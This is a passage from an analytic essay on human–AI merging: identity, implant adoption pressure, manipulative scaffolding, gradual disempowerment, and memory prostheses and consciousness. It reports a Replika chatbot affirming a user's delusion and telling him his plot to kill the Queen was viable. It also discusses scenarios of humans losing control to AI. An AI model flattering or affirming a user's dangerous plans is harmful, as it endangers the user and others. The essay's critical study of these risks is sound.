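Schneider directs the argument partly at a theory of identity that many advocates of merging hold. On that theory, a person is a pattern of memories, character and ways of processing information, and she survives as long as the pattern does. But radical enhancement is meant to change the pattern. If someone gains vast new memory, thinks in new ways and loses old habits of mind, the theory may imply that she no longer exists. Its defenders need to say how much change a pattern can survive, and Schneider thinks they have no good answer. Separately, she adds that nobody knows whether artificial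 replacement parts could support consciousness.

The obvious reply is that people change greatly anyway. A woman of 50 shares few habits or memories with the child she was at five, yet few people would say that the child died. An enhancement that took decades might resemble growing up. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to the person now, whether or not the two are strictly identical.

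Parfit's view weakens Schneider's objection, but if the merged being only has to carry on enough of a person's psychology, it matters which parts carry over. Someone who wants to keep control of AI presumably wants her considered aims to survive, so a successor with her childhood memories and the machine's aims would be no use to her. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues more bluntly that humanity as a whole would disappear even in Altman's good outcome.

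Schneider's worry hardly applies to present implants. A man who moves a pointer by imagining a hand movement remains himself on any serious theory of identity. But an implant this shallow doesn't overcome Bostrom's limit on understanding, which is a problem for advocates of merging. A device that overcame it would have to be involved in memory and judgement, and Schneider's question would then be hard to avoid. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, likewise conclude that such implants raise questions about who people are and ought to be, beyond the practical pros and cons.

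### Russell's objection about the earlier mistake

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have probably already made a mistake. He would rather build AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them.

Advocates can accept that somebody made a mistake but reply that it's too late to undo it. Altman thinks that scientific progress "probably cannot be stopped", and Pugnet expects outside control of AI to last only a few years. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that restraining AI would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It also says that it's hard to imagine people keeping a grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. If that's right, surgery could be the best remaining option, even if foolish decisions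 made it necessary.

But the reply has a timing problem. Implant makers are only now starting late-stage trials in very ill patients, and healthy people would reasonably demand much stronger evidence of safety before agreeing to brain surgery. If dangerous AI is a few years away, implants won't be ready for more than a tiny number of people. If it's decades away, researchers also have decades to work on Russell's alternative. The argument for merging works only if AI safety fails slowly enough for implants to arrive but too quickly for anyone to fix it.

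Altman also ends his post by calling for worldwide coordination. If people around the world could agree on how billions of them should merge with AI, they could probably agree on some limits to AI too.

### "Someone you work with will get it first"

Phoenix expects people to get implants because of competition, rather than concern for the survival of the species. In his talk, which Politico reported and the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) excerpts, he predicted, "Someone you work with will get it first." He said you would hold out for a while, as you did with the smartphone, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with".

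As a forecast this is plausible. It's also an odd way to defend human control, because the person in the story doesn't want the implant and gets it anyway. A small example shows how everyone could end up worse off. Two colleagues compete for the same bonus. An implant costs its owner 3 points in risk and inconvenience, and if only one of them has it, she takes 10 points from the other. The numbers are invented, and show the result for the first colleague:

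| | The other refuses | The other gets an implant |
|---|---|---|
| **She refuses** | 0 | −10 |
| **She gets an implant** | 7 | −3 |

She and her colleague each do better with the implant whatever the other does, so both get one. They end up at −3, when they could have stayed at 0 if neither had got one.

The result changes if the implant also makes people more productive instead of only helping them beat each other. If having an implant adds 5 points, two people who both get one end up at 2, which is better than refusing. Literacy similarly gave the first readers an advantage over their neighbours, but a society where everyone reads is also better off. Advocates of merging can fairly say that people accept this kind of pressure all the time and that giving in to it is still a choice.

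Whether merging with AI is a good choice depends partly on whether people can reverse it. Someone who resents her smartphone can leave it in a drawer, though doing so may hurt her at work. Altman says that he became badly addicted to the internet and that resisting it took real effort, even without an implant. An implant user who changes her mind may need another operation, and by then her employer may expect her to have the device. Some people are already planning their lives around implants that don't exist yet. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until such a device can increase their intelligence.

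The pressure needn't be irresistible, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticizes advocates for almost always describing the merge as inevitable. People make the rules under which colleagues compete. Cyclists face the same incentives to take drugs, and anti-doping rules protect riders who would rather not. A law that stopped employers from asking for implants could similarly protect reluctant workers, at least within one country.

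## The view that close coupling weakens human agency

A law against compulsory implants would help workers who don't want one, but not a worker who gladly accepts a device and comes to rely on it. Some critics think her agency is at greater risk. Their argument starts from the constant access and automatic trust that, for Clark and Chalmers, help make Otto's notebook part of his mind. A modern assistant also adapts to its user's habits, so it can fit her closely.

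Each of these features would also help someone who wanted to steer her. If she consults the device all day, there are more chances to influence her. If she trusts it automatically, she is unlikely to notice a slanted answer. And if it has adapted to her, whoever runs it has a detailed record of what persuades her. Closer coupling therefore leaves her more exposed to influence, even when the device works well and she is delighted with it.

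But people can be exposed to harm without being harmed. A surgeon could easily kill an anaesthetized patient but almost never wants to. To show that coupling weakens agency, critics have to identify someone who gains by exploiting users' exposure, or explain how users are harmed even though nobody intends it.

### The abacus and the satnav

In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer distinguishes two kinds of cognitive artifact, or object that helps people remember, search or calculate, to describe a loss that nobody intends. He calls abacuses, slide rules and maps complementary. An expert with an abacus eventually stops needing it because she can work with a mental model of it instead. He calls a mechanical calculator or a satnav competitive. It supplies the answer or the route, and when people lose it they are "no better than when we started".

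Krakauer also fears that competitive artifacts can leave people worse off, not just no better off, because he thinks they threaten the abilities people already have. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to measure a person's unaided skill before she uses the device (s₀), her performance with it (s₁), and her unaided skill after she has used it for a while (s₂).

- Complementary: s₂ > s₀
- Competitive, with no skill lost: s₁ > s₀ and s₂ = s₀
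- Competitive, with skill lost: s₁ > s₀ and s₂ < s₀

Suppose a driver can find six addresses out of ten on her own and all ten with a satnav. If she can still find six on her own after a year of using it, her unaided ability hasn't changed. If she can find only four, the satnav may have weakened that ability, though a researcher would need to compare her with drivers who never had one.

The same object can fall on either side, depending on how it is used. A chess player who studies her defeats with a program may improve, while one who uses it to choose every move probably won't. Not every lost skill matters. Few people regret that they can't use a table of logarithms. Losing a skill affects agency when a person needs it to choose her aims or to check what the device is doing. Most of Krakauer's examples are of this sort. He worries less about a hostile superintelligence than about a health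 tracker that picks its user's lunch, or recommendations that weaken her ability to explore options and exercise judgement. He compares their users to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who ate the lotus and stopped wanting to go home. The sailors could still row, so measuring skill wouldn't detect this kind of harm.

### How slot machines exploit their players

Philosophers use "scaffolding" for outside structure that changes how much thinking a task takes. For example, a month planner laid out in columns lets its owner spot two free days in a row at a glance, which would take far longer with a bag of loose notes. Most examples in the literature help the user, but Timms and Spurrett argue in *Hostile Scaffolding* that some scaffolding is hostile, meaning that it changes a task in ways that undermine the interests of the person attempting it and serve someone else's. Bad design alone doesn't make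 scaffolding hostile. If a planner wastes its owner's time and a rival happens to benefit, the planner is hostile only if the rival helped bring that about, perhaps by recommending it to slow her down.

Timms and Spurrett use the slot machine as their main example. They focus on the decision whether to keep playing rather than on winning, because many players don't expect to win overall. The interests of player and casino diverge over this decision, since a player who stops playing stops losing money.

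Players could roughly estimate the odds on an early mechanical slot machine by watching its reels. In later machines, a random number generator decides the result, and the reels stop in positions that match it. A method patented in 1984 lets designers assign many more of the random outcomes to blank positions than to winning ones. For example, if three reels each show ten equally likely positions, one of them a bell, three bells come up on average once in 10³, or 1,000, plays. If the generator instead picks from 64 outcomes for each reel, and only one leads to the bell, three bells come up once in 64³, or 262,144, plays, though the reels look the same. If 32 of the other outcomes lead to the two blanks beside the bell, each reel also stops one place away from it half the time, compared with a fifth of the time if all ten positions were equally likely. These numbers are invented, but real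 machines produce extra near misses in this way. Several studies have found that near misses keep people playing, although some researchers don't accept the effect.

Some slot machines let players stop the reels with a button. The button gave them no control over the result, but players who had one seemed to feel that it did. They played for significantly longer, and the casino profited from their sense of agency.

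Casinos also adapt to individuals. They record each player's bets, losses, breaks and speed of play. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would estimate each customer's "pain point", the loss at which she was likely to leave, and send an employee with vouchers shortly before she reached it. The best customers disliked the interruptions, so casinos turned to less intrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine.

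Kim Sterelny warned that other people might tamper with Otto's notebook, but doubted that anyone would often manipulate resources that many people share. Changing the maps in an underground station would be expensive, and the culprit would gain nothing from misleading thousands of passengers. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole building and profits from anyone who stays. A phone app has similar control over what its user sees, and it also reports what she does.

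The reply is convincing where a company earns more the longer people stay, but weaker for an assistant sold at a flat monthly price, since every answer costs the company money. If Timms and Spurrett are right, we should expect steering to be most common where it is profitable, and companies to keep the features responsible even when users would be better off without them. A researcher with access to an app could remove a suspect feature for a random group of users, see whether they end their sessions sooner, and later ask them which version they would choose.

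### Suggestions that arrive in the middle of a thought

A slot machine influences a decision that the player already faces. Generative AI can act earlier, while a person is still working out what she wants to say or do. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this midtention. Their first example is harmless and doesn't involve AI. A woman at a conference calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring, then starts to criticize his writing but can't find the right word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and she finishes her sentence with it. She already held the opinion, and by accepting the word she made it her own.

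By their definition, midtention occurs when a generative system's contribution becomes a constitutive part of someone's intentional creation of something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it. They describe such exchanges by their depth and width. Depth is how fine-grained the exchange is, from a whole email down to a single word or letter, with brain-computer interfaces at the deepest end. Width is how much the system draws on, from the last word she typed to everything she has ever written and read. Asking a chatbot for a finished email is shallow and resembles conversation, because she can read the result as someone else's work and reject it. Accepting suggested words as she types is deeper. If the system is also wide, it will often suggest what she was about to write, and she will find it hard to tell its suggestions from her own thoughts.

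They then imagine a company selling access to this process. A diner wearing AI glasses can't decide on a wine, and a voice in her ear names a white that suits the fish, the weather and her taste. Two other wines on the list would have suited her just as well, but the maker of this one had paid for promotion. They call such a market an "intention economy".

The diner may not have lost any autonomy. She likes the wine, and on reflection she might not mind that the glasses tipped her choice among three good options. She would have a stronger complaint if they did this at every meal, or with her choice of news. This kind of steering is hard to object to because each choice looks acceptable by itself.

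Midtention by definition requires the person to feel like the author of her choice, so asking her whether the choice was hers can't show how much the glasses contributed. An experimenter would have to vary the suggestion at random. Suppose that diners choose each of three wines a third of the time without a suggestion, but 60% choose whichever wine the glasses name. The suggestion then raises the share choosing that wine by about 27 percentage points, even if every diner says she decided for herself.

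Other software acts before a person begins to form an intention. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized a division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Riva (2025) develops a proposal he and his colleagues published in 2024 to add a "System 0", the layer of search engines, recommendation systems and language models that sorts and selects information before either kind of thinking starts. A shop owner may compare three carriers without a mistake and never learn of a fourth because her search results left it out.

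Editors and librarians have always selected what other people see, but System 0 selects separately for each person, responds to what she does and runs continuously. People who read the same newspaper can argue about the same front page, and Riva fears that people who receive different facts will lose the common ground they need to argue with each other. The name "System 0" makes an outside influence sound like part of the user. Systems 1 and 2 describe how a person thinks, whereas a recommendation system usually belongs to a company with its own aims.

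People rarely notice infrastructure until it breaks, so Riva suggests letting people get used to AI that sorts information for them, then withdrawing it to see what they can no longer do. Almost anyone is slower for a while after losing a familiar tool, so a brief slowdown would prove little. The signs of dependence would be a lasting deficit or a failure to look for options that people without the AI still look for.

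### A delusion with a chatbot in it

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, recounts that he had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, and the chatbot affirmed this. When he described the plot, it told him that he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable.

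Osler calls this a distributed delusion, a false belief that spans a person and an AI system and develops through their exchanges. She argues that the chatbot played two roles at once, which doesn't require it to have believed anything. Like Otto's notebook, it helped him store and develop his ideas. Unlike a notebook, it also seemed like another person, and its agreement gave his story the kind of confirmation that people usually get from each other. But a friend can also object, and a married couple who recall a holiday together correct each other's mistakes as well as filling in details. A chatbot that mostly agrees confirms what its user says without correcting it.

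One case can't show what the chatbot caused. Chail had clinically diagnosed delusions, and nobody knows whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. Adams and Aizawa could also object, as they do to the extended mind, that the belief was Chail's alone, however much the chatbot encouraged it.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement. If such a belief depends on conversations with the chatbot, it should weaken when they stop or when the chatbot starts to disagree. If it continues unchanged, the person is sustaining it without the chatbot's help, whatever first produced it. Researchers could not ethically reinforce anyone's delusions, but they could study users before and after a company makes its chatbot less agreeable.

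Chail had plenty of agency in the sense of control, because he set an aim and carried out most of a plan. But he lacked autonomy, assuming he would have rejected the aim if he had been able to reflect on it properly. A companion that kept agreeing with him made such reflection less likely.

### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose control collectively, even if no individual's thinking is impaired. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society, which could end in an existential catastrophe. Their scenario could arise from existing trends and incentives, without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough.

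The shop owner's agent shows how this might begin. If it gets her cheaper deliveries, her competitors will want agents too, and then none of them can easily go back to negotiating in person. The carriers start using agents to deal with the shops' agents. Everyone has made a sensible decision, but together these decisions take people out of the negotiations without anyone having chosen that result. Suppose people hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year. After 20 years they make 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the decisions they used to make, although no single year brought a dramatic change.

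*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version of the scenario, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Employers and governments listen to workers partly because they need workers' labour and taxes, so displaced workers may also lose bargaining power, even if someone else pays their bills.

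Counting decisions can exaggerate the loss, however. A board makes few of a company's decisions but can dismiss the manager who makes the rest. Making twelve per cent of decisions might be enough if it included the power to take back the other 88. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People who were losing their livelihoods might well interrupt that progress through elections, strikes or violence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think that societies can manage the risk by moderating AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen people's, though they expect this to require international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

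If the argument is right, workers' share of national income should fall, governments should rely less on taxing people's work, and institutions should change their decisions less often in response to objections from the people they affect. The last sign matters most, because a falling share for workers might only mean that the owners of AI systems were getting richer, in which case some people would be losing power to other people.

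### Humans as the mitochondria

Phoenix recommended merging with AI as the next major evolutionary transition. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg draw a less comfortable conclusion from the same comparison in their 2025 *PNAS* opinion piece, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (opening reproduced on Bownds's blog, 2025). An evolutionary individual is a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Genes that once copied themselves separately became parts of chromosomes, and cells became parts of bodies. Rainey and Hochberg argue that humans and AI could come to depend on each other so much that selection would act on the combination.

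The parts of a new individual usually lose much of their independence, some more than others. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that the ancestors of mitochondria became subordinate, while their partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. He finds nothing in evolutionary theory that guarantees the side that starts a partnership will end up controlling it. People could therefore become subordinate to AI even though they made it.

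The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which people contribute reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. It quotes Hochberg as saying that this would not be "necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organization. That reassurance applies more to the organization as a whole than to its members. Unlike mitochondria, people have plans that can be frustrated, and they have no reason to welcome a stable arrangement that disregards those plans.

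The idea is speculative and was proposed as such. Its main strength is that it sets strict conditions. Selection can act on combinations of humans and AI only if the combinations vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Tools and language changed the course of human evolution without meeting these conditions, and so far AI hasn't met them either. Companies retrain their models and keep the improvements, but humans and AI systems don't reproduce as pairs.

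Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested how selection could come to act on humans and AI together. Each child would receive an AI device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices, and so would inherit algorithms as well as genes. Selection on such pairs would take a very long time because human generations are long. It could act sooner on businesses, which already vary and compete but don't normally reproduce. If a firm's routines, training and decisions were all encoded in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new firm and recruit new people to work with it. The market would then favour the systems that spread best, and Rainey expects that firms would eventually select and keep employees who complied with the AI systems.

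Researchers could check this version's predictions within a few decades. New firms should resemble the firms their AI systems came from more than other competitors. The traits they inherit should affect how many further copies appear. Employees who follow the system's decisions should keep their jobs longer than those who question them, even with good reason.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one. A human–AI combination could meet all of Rainey's conditions and still lack the organization a mind requires. People would then have given up their independence to something with no aims of its own.

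### Dependence, domination and choice

Critics of coupling can't treat influence as a loss of agency in itself, because all human thought depends on other people. If accepting a word from outside weakens a person's agency, then so does ordinary conversation. Osler herself describes how people work out their life stories with friends and therapists, whose questions direct attention to some events and away from others. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that jazz musicians shape each other's phrases as they improvise, and nobody thinks they would have more agency playing alone.

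They can answer that chatbots differ from friends. A friend has her own memory of what happened, and different friends disagree, whereas millions of people may receive suggestions from the same few companies. The question is partly empirical. If talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend, people should catch about as many of their own mistakes with either.

Depending on something doesn't mean that anyone is in charge of you, either. The theorist Katherine Hayles observes that food supplies, transport and electricity grids now rely completely on computers, but this doesn't show that the computers, or the people who run them, dominate everyone else. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination as exposure to someone's power to interfere at will. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes. Someone with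 a pacemaker depends on it for her life, but she isn't dominated as long as her doctor can't reprogram it on a whim.

Pettit's distinction between dependence and domination answers critics who object to reliance itself, but it supports a narrower complaint. A company that can change an assistant without notice has power over anyone who can't manage without it, even if it never abuses that power. Users could be protected without loosening the coupling if they had a right to be told about changes, to know who pays for suggestions and to take their data elsewhere. The best time to look for domination is after a company makes a change that users hate, because users who can leave or get the change reversed were dependent but not dominated.

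Advocates of coupling also say that good supports give people more choices, and critics mostly agree. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on harmful scaffolding, say that they and their contributors all think outside supports significantly benefit people's mental lives. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo see a use for predictable AI suggestions, since a writer can read them and deliberately write something different. *Becoming human in the age of AI* argues that the adaptability that let humans settle every continent will shape how they develop alongside AI.

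Under Timms and Spurrett's definitions, both sides can be right about the same device, because whether scaffolding is benign or hostile depends on the task. The AI glasses could help the diner read the menu and then exploit her when she orders. If an assistant enlarges her choices, it should also help her with aims that bring its maker no profit. One could test this by asking it to find a cheaper rival and cancel her subscription.

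## What working implants show about the possibility of machine minds

An AI assistant could find a cheaper service and cancel a subscription without experiencing anything. Some people still think a machine could have a mind, and one argument for this starts from implants that already do the work of some nerve tissue. If engineers kept replacing tissue until a whole brain was electronic, the argument goes, they would have built a mind out of electronics.

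"Mind" can mean a set of abilities, such as remembering and reasoning, or it can mean conscious experience, such as how a headache feels or how red looks. An implant that improves someone's memory is evidence about the abilities. Whether it is also evidence about conscious experience depends on a thought experiment that philosophers have argued over for decades.

### From the heart to the hippocampus

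A pacemaker delivers a small electrical pulse when the heart's own pacemaker cells are late, and the heart muscle contracts. Living tissue can therefore respond to an artificial signal much as it does to a natural one, although the cells that the device stands in for play no part in thinking.

Cochlear implants are relevant to the possibility of machine minds because they change what a person experiences. In a healthy inner ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into nerve signals. The implant's processor divides sound into frequency bands, and usually between 12 and 22 electrodes send matching pulses to different stretches of the auditory nerve. Speech often sounds strange at first and becomes clearer over months as the brain learns to interpret the pulses. People born deaf who get their first implant as adults usually understand much less speech than those who got one as toddlers,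 which suggests that hearing depends heavily on a brain that learned to hear early. The implant replaces the ear's conversion of sound into nerve signals, but the brain still interprets those signals, so someone who doubts that a machine could hear has no reason to change her mind.

The experimental hippocampal memory prosthesis works inside the brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, is essential for forming new memories of events, and signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines a memory prosthesis as a device that bypasses damaged tissue by recording signals on one side of the damage and delivering patterned pulses on the other. Deep brain stimulation, by contrast, usually delivers the same pulses whatever the cells are doing.

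Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and colleagues developed the best-known version. Their program predicts when each CA1 cell should fire. In simplified form:

w = u + a + ε, and the cell fires when w ≥ θ

Here u is the effect of recent firing in CA3, a is the after-effect of the cell's own last firing, ε is random noise and θ is the threshold. The formula describes only how the cell's output depends on its input, not what the cell is made of. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, describes how the team chemically damaged the link between CA3 and CA1 in rats and bridged it with a chip. In those rats, the chip took over a job from brain tissue. They succeeded in more than 90% of trials on a memory task with the chip, and in fewer than 50% without it.

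### The memory prosthesis in people

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, report the first human test. The eight patients already had electrodes in their brains so doctors could find the source of their epileptic seizures, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). Each patient saw an image, then a blank screen, and then picked the image out of four or five. The team recorded the firing patterns that went with correct answers, built a model for each patient and used it to stimulate CA1, a part of the hippocampus, while the patient studied new images.

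Performance rose by 37% on the short task and by 35% when patients tried to recognize photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 68.5% correct would count as a 37% gain.

Unlike the rats, the patients still had a working link between CA3 and CA1, and the device added pulses to this functioning tissue. Hampson described the stimulation as a boost, "not as a replacement for innate memory function".

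A larger study followed. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, tested 25 people with epilepsy and stimulated 24 of them. Thirteen received pulses from the original model. Fifteen, including four of those thirteen, received pulses from a second model, which stores one fixed pattern for each category of image, such as animals or tools. The team compared patterns meant to help with no stimulation and with patterns that were random or belonged to the wrong category. The figures show how often patients later recognized the images:

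| Memory before surgery | Patients | Matching pattern | No stimulation | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 12 | 75.5% | 61.9% | 56.4% |
| Normal | 12 | 83.0% | 76.1% | 75.9% |

The last column matters because if any current had helped, the team would have had no evidence that it had found a memory code. Patients with impaired memory who received the original model recognized 73.1% of images with the matching pattern, 54.9% without stimulation and 40.3% with random pulses, although one patient's score of 12.5% lowers the random-pulse average.

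However, the analysis probably overstates the device's benefit. The team left out pictures of buildings, on which the second model's stimulation had always made performance worse. Its reason was that the category mixed houses with bridges and arenas, but it already knew the result when it made the decision. It also sorted patients by memory and past head injury after the experiment, which left some groups with only two or three people.

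The group's 2024 paper, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues), includes the building category again and examines the second model in 14 patients, 12 of whom also appear in the 2022 paper. Of 67 combinations of patient and category, matching stimulation significantly improved memory in nine and worsened it in five. Overall, three patients did better and four did worse. Patterns from the wrong category improved memory in seven combinations and worsened it in nine, so the patterns were less specific to their categories than the team had intended.

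These numbers are very noisy. With the usual 5% threshold, 67 comparisons would produce about three significant results by chance. Each patient had only six or seven stimulated trials per category, and the team puts the study's statistical power at about 10%, so it would miss about nine in ten real effects. Nearly all the improvements came from the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. That pattern may indicate whom the device could help, but the group needs to test it on new patients.

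Reviewers were still cautious in August 2026. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, write that researchers have not yet established whether the effect holds in larger groups and other tasks. According to Freethink's *Brain-zapping tech improves memory by more than 50%*, the electrodes reached only 40 to 100 neurons, and Song thinks a practical device would need to stimulate hundreds or thousands. Ballon (2026), in *From Alzheimer’s to PTSD*, reports that Song now wants to study how memories form in everyday life and hopes to restore them later.

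A rival approach stimulates the brain when memory is likely to fail, instead of trying to reproduce firing patterns. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026), a program identified moments when a patient was likely to forget a word and then stimulated another part of the brain, which improved recall. Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania has long worked on predicting such moments. Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026) reports that in March the Food and Drug Administration gave the group's implant a "Breakthrough Device Designation", which can speed up review but isn't approval. A device that only chooses when to stimulate the brain may turn out to be the better treatment, but the chip in the rats is stronger evidence that electronics can do a brain region's work.

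### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

No experiment comes close to replacing a whole brain, so philosophers imagine one. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses the case to defend the view that two systems with the same detailed organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. By organization he means how the state of each part depends on the earlier states of the other parts and on what comes in from outside. His argument runs as follows:

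1. Suppose that an electronic copy of a person's brain, with exactly the same organization, would have no experience.
2. A surgeon could then turn the person into the copy by swapping neurons one at a time for chips that give the same output for every input.
3. Each swap leaves the rest of the brain receiving the signals it would have received anyway, so the person behaves the same throughout.
4. The person has experience at the start and none at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly or fade.
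5. Neither is plausible, so the copy probably has experience after all.

If experience vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron would end a full mental life, and a surgeon could turn experience on and off by switching that one cell back and forth. Chalmers points out that the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps, and that any point for the jump, such as halfway through the swaps, would be arbitrary.

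Chalmers illustrates the problem with fading by imagining Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and cannot find out. Some brain-damaged patients do insist they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly.

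John Searle, a philosopher who holds that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, tells the story differently. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he imagines being the patient as the chips go in. His vision disappears and he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." The patient knows what is happening but has lost control of his behaviour. His experience shrinks to nothing while the doctors conclude that the operation is going well. If that could happen, normal behaviour would not prove that the patient was still conscious.

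Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could produce the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done in the original brain, where they supported the thought "Nice basketball game", and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. A new belief such as "I can't see anything" ought to make some difference to what happens in the system, but by hypothesis nothing is different. Searle could object that silicon has replaced living cells, but he would then have to explain why that change produces this particular belief when nothing in the processing corresponds to it.

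In a less dramatic version of Searle's story, experience fades and the patient never notices. Chalmers's reply doesn't rule this out, so he has to rely on his claim that a rational person could not be so wrong about her own experience. He supports it with a second thought experiment, in which a surgeon installs a switch between a small part of the brain and its silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch might make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this absurd, but Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that introspection could easily miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals either way.

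Schwitzgebel seems right that people's accuracy about their experience in ordinary life is poor evidence of how accurate they would be with half their neurons replaced. Chalmers fairly claims not to have proved his conclusion, only to have shown that it is harder to deny than it looked.

### Schneider's chip test

Susan Schneider, who doubts that a person could survive a merger with AI, proposes in *Artificial You* actually carrying out the thought experiment. While the patient was awake, surgeons would put a chip in place of a part of the brain that supports consciousness, then ask her whether anything had changed. If she said part of her visual experience had gone, and better chips of the same type didn't bring it back, that would be a reason to think such chips can't support consciousness. If she noticed no loss, that would be a reason to think they can.

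The trouble is that her answer is also behaviour. If the chip gives the rest of her brain exactly the signals it received before, she will say that nothing has changed, whether or not it has. Chalmers says the same about his switch, since he would report a constant red throughout. One can put the objection in terms of odds:

odds after her report = odds before × P(she reports no change if chips support experience) / P(she reports no change if they don't)

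With a perfect duplicate, both probabilities are 1, so her report leaves the odds where they were.

An imperfect chip could produce a different report, but the cause would be uncertain. If the patient said that her vision had gone dim, the chip might be unable to support experience, or it might be sending the wrong signals to the parts of her brain that produce speech. Researchers could still learn something from Schneider's test if many chips of one material matched the missing tissue on every measure engineers could think of, and patients kept reporting a loss. That would suggest that the tissue did something the engineers had failed to copy. Advocates of merging would hope for the opposite result, a patient who feels fine, but that result is much harder to interpret.

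### How far the record reaches

The rats with the bridged hippocampus are the best evidence that a device can take over a job inside the brain. But that job was narrow, and doing it doesn't show that devices could do all the others. A neuron also responds to chemicals around it and changes its connections over a lifetime. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with the possibility that only materials like the brain's can have the organization that consciousness requires. If that were so, the principle would be true, but it would never apply to a silicon system. Better implants could gradually make that possibility less likely by matching more of what neurons do.

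Even a perfect hippocampal prosthesis would reveal little about whether machines can be conscious. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still held conversations, did crosswords and enjoyed jokes. A patient with an artificial hippocampus could likewise be conscious because of the rest of her brain.

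Chalmers's argument also applies only to a system that copies a conscious brain's organization in enough detail to reproduce all its behaviour. Today's language models learn to predict text and don't copy any brain in that detail, so someone could accept the whole argument and still have no view about whether a chatbot experiences anything.

What an AI system can do doesn't depend on whether it experiences anything. The shop owner's agent can compare carriers and cancel her contract in either case, and she will then need a new carrier.

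## Whether an action made through a brain implant feels like one's own

Someone who moves a paralysed hand through an implant may feel that she made the movement, or that it happened to her. How much researchers can learn from this sense of agency depends on what produces it.

### Prediction and comparison

The best-known explanation is the comparator account. When a person reaches for a light switch, her brain sends a command to the muscles and also uses that command to predict what she will see and feel. It then compares the prediction with what her senses report:

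mismatch = sensed result − predicted result

If the mismatch is close to zero, she feels that she made the movement. If someone else lifts her arm, she has sent no command and made no prediction, so the movement feels done to her. Neuroscientists first used this idea to explain how people learn and control movements. It also explains why people can hardly tickle themselves. The brain predicts the touch and dampens the sensation.

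The account is hard to test in healthy people because the command to move, the felt movement and the seen movement nearly always go together. Researchers can show a volunteer a false picture of her hand, but they can't easily make the hand itself do the opposite of what she commands. They can do this with a paralysed person who has an implant, because his commands never reach his muscles. The researchers can read his command and then decide what his hand does.

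### A hand that sometimes did the opposite

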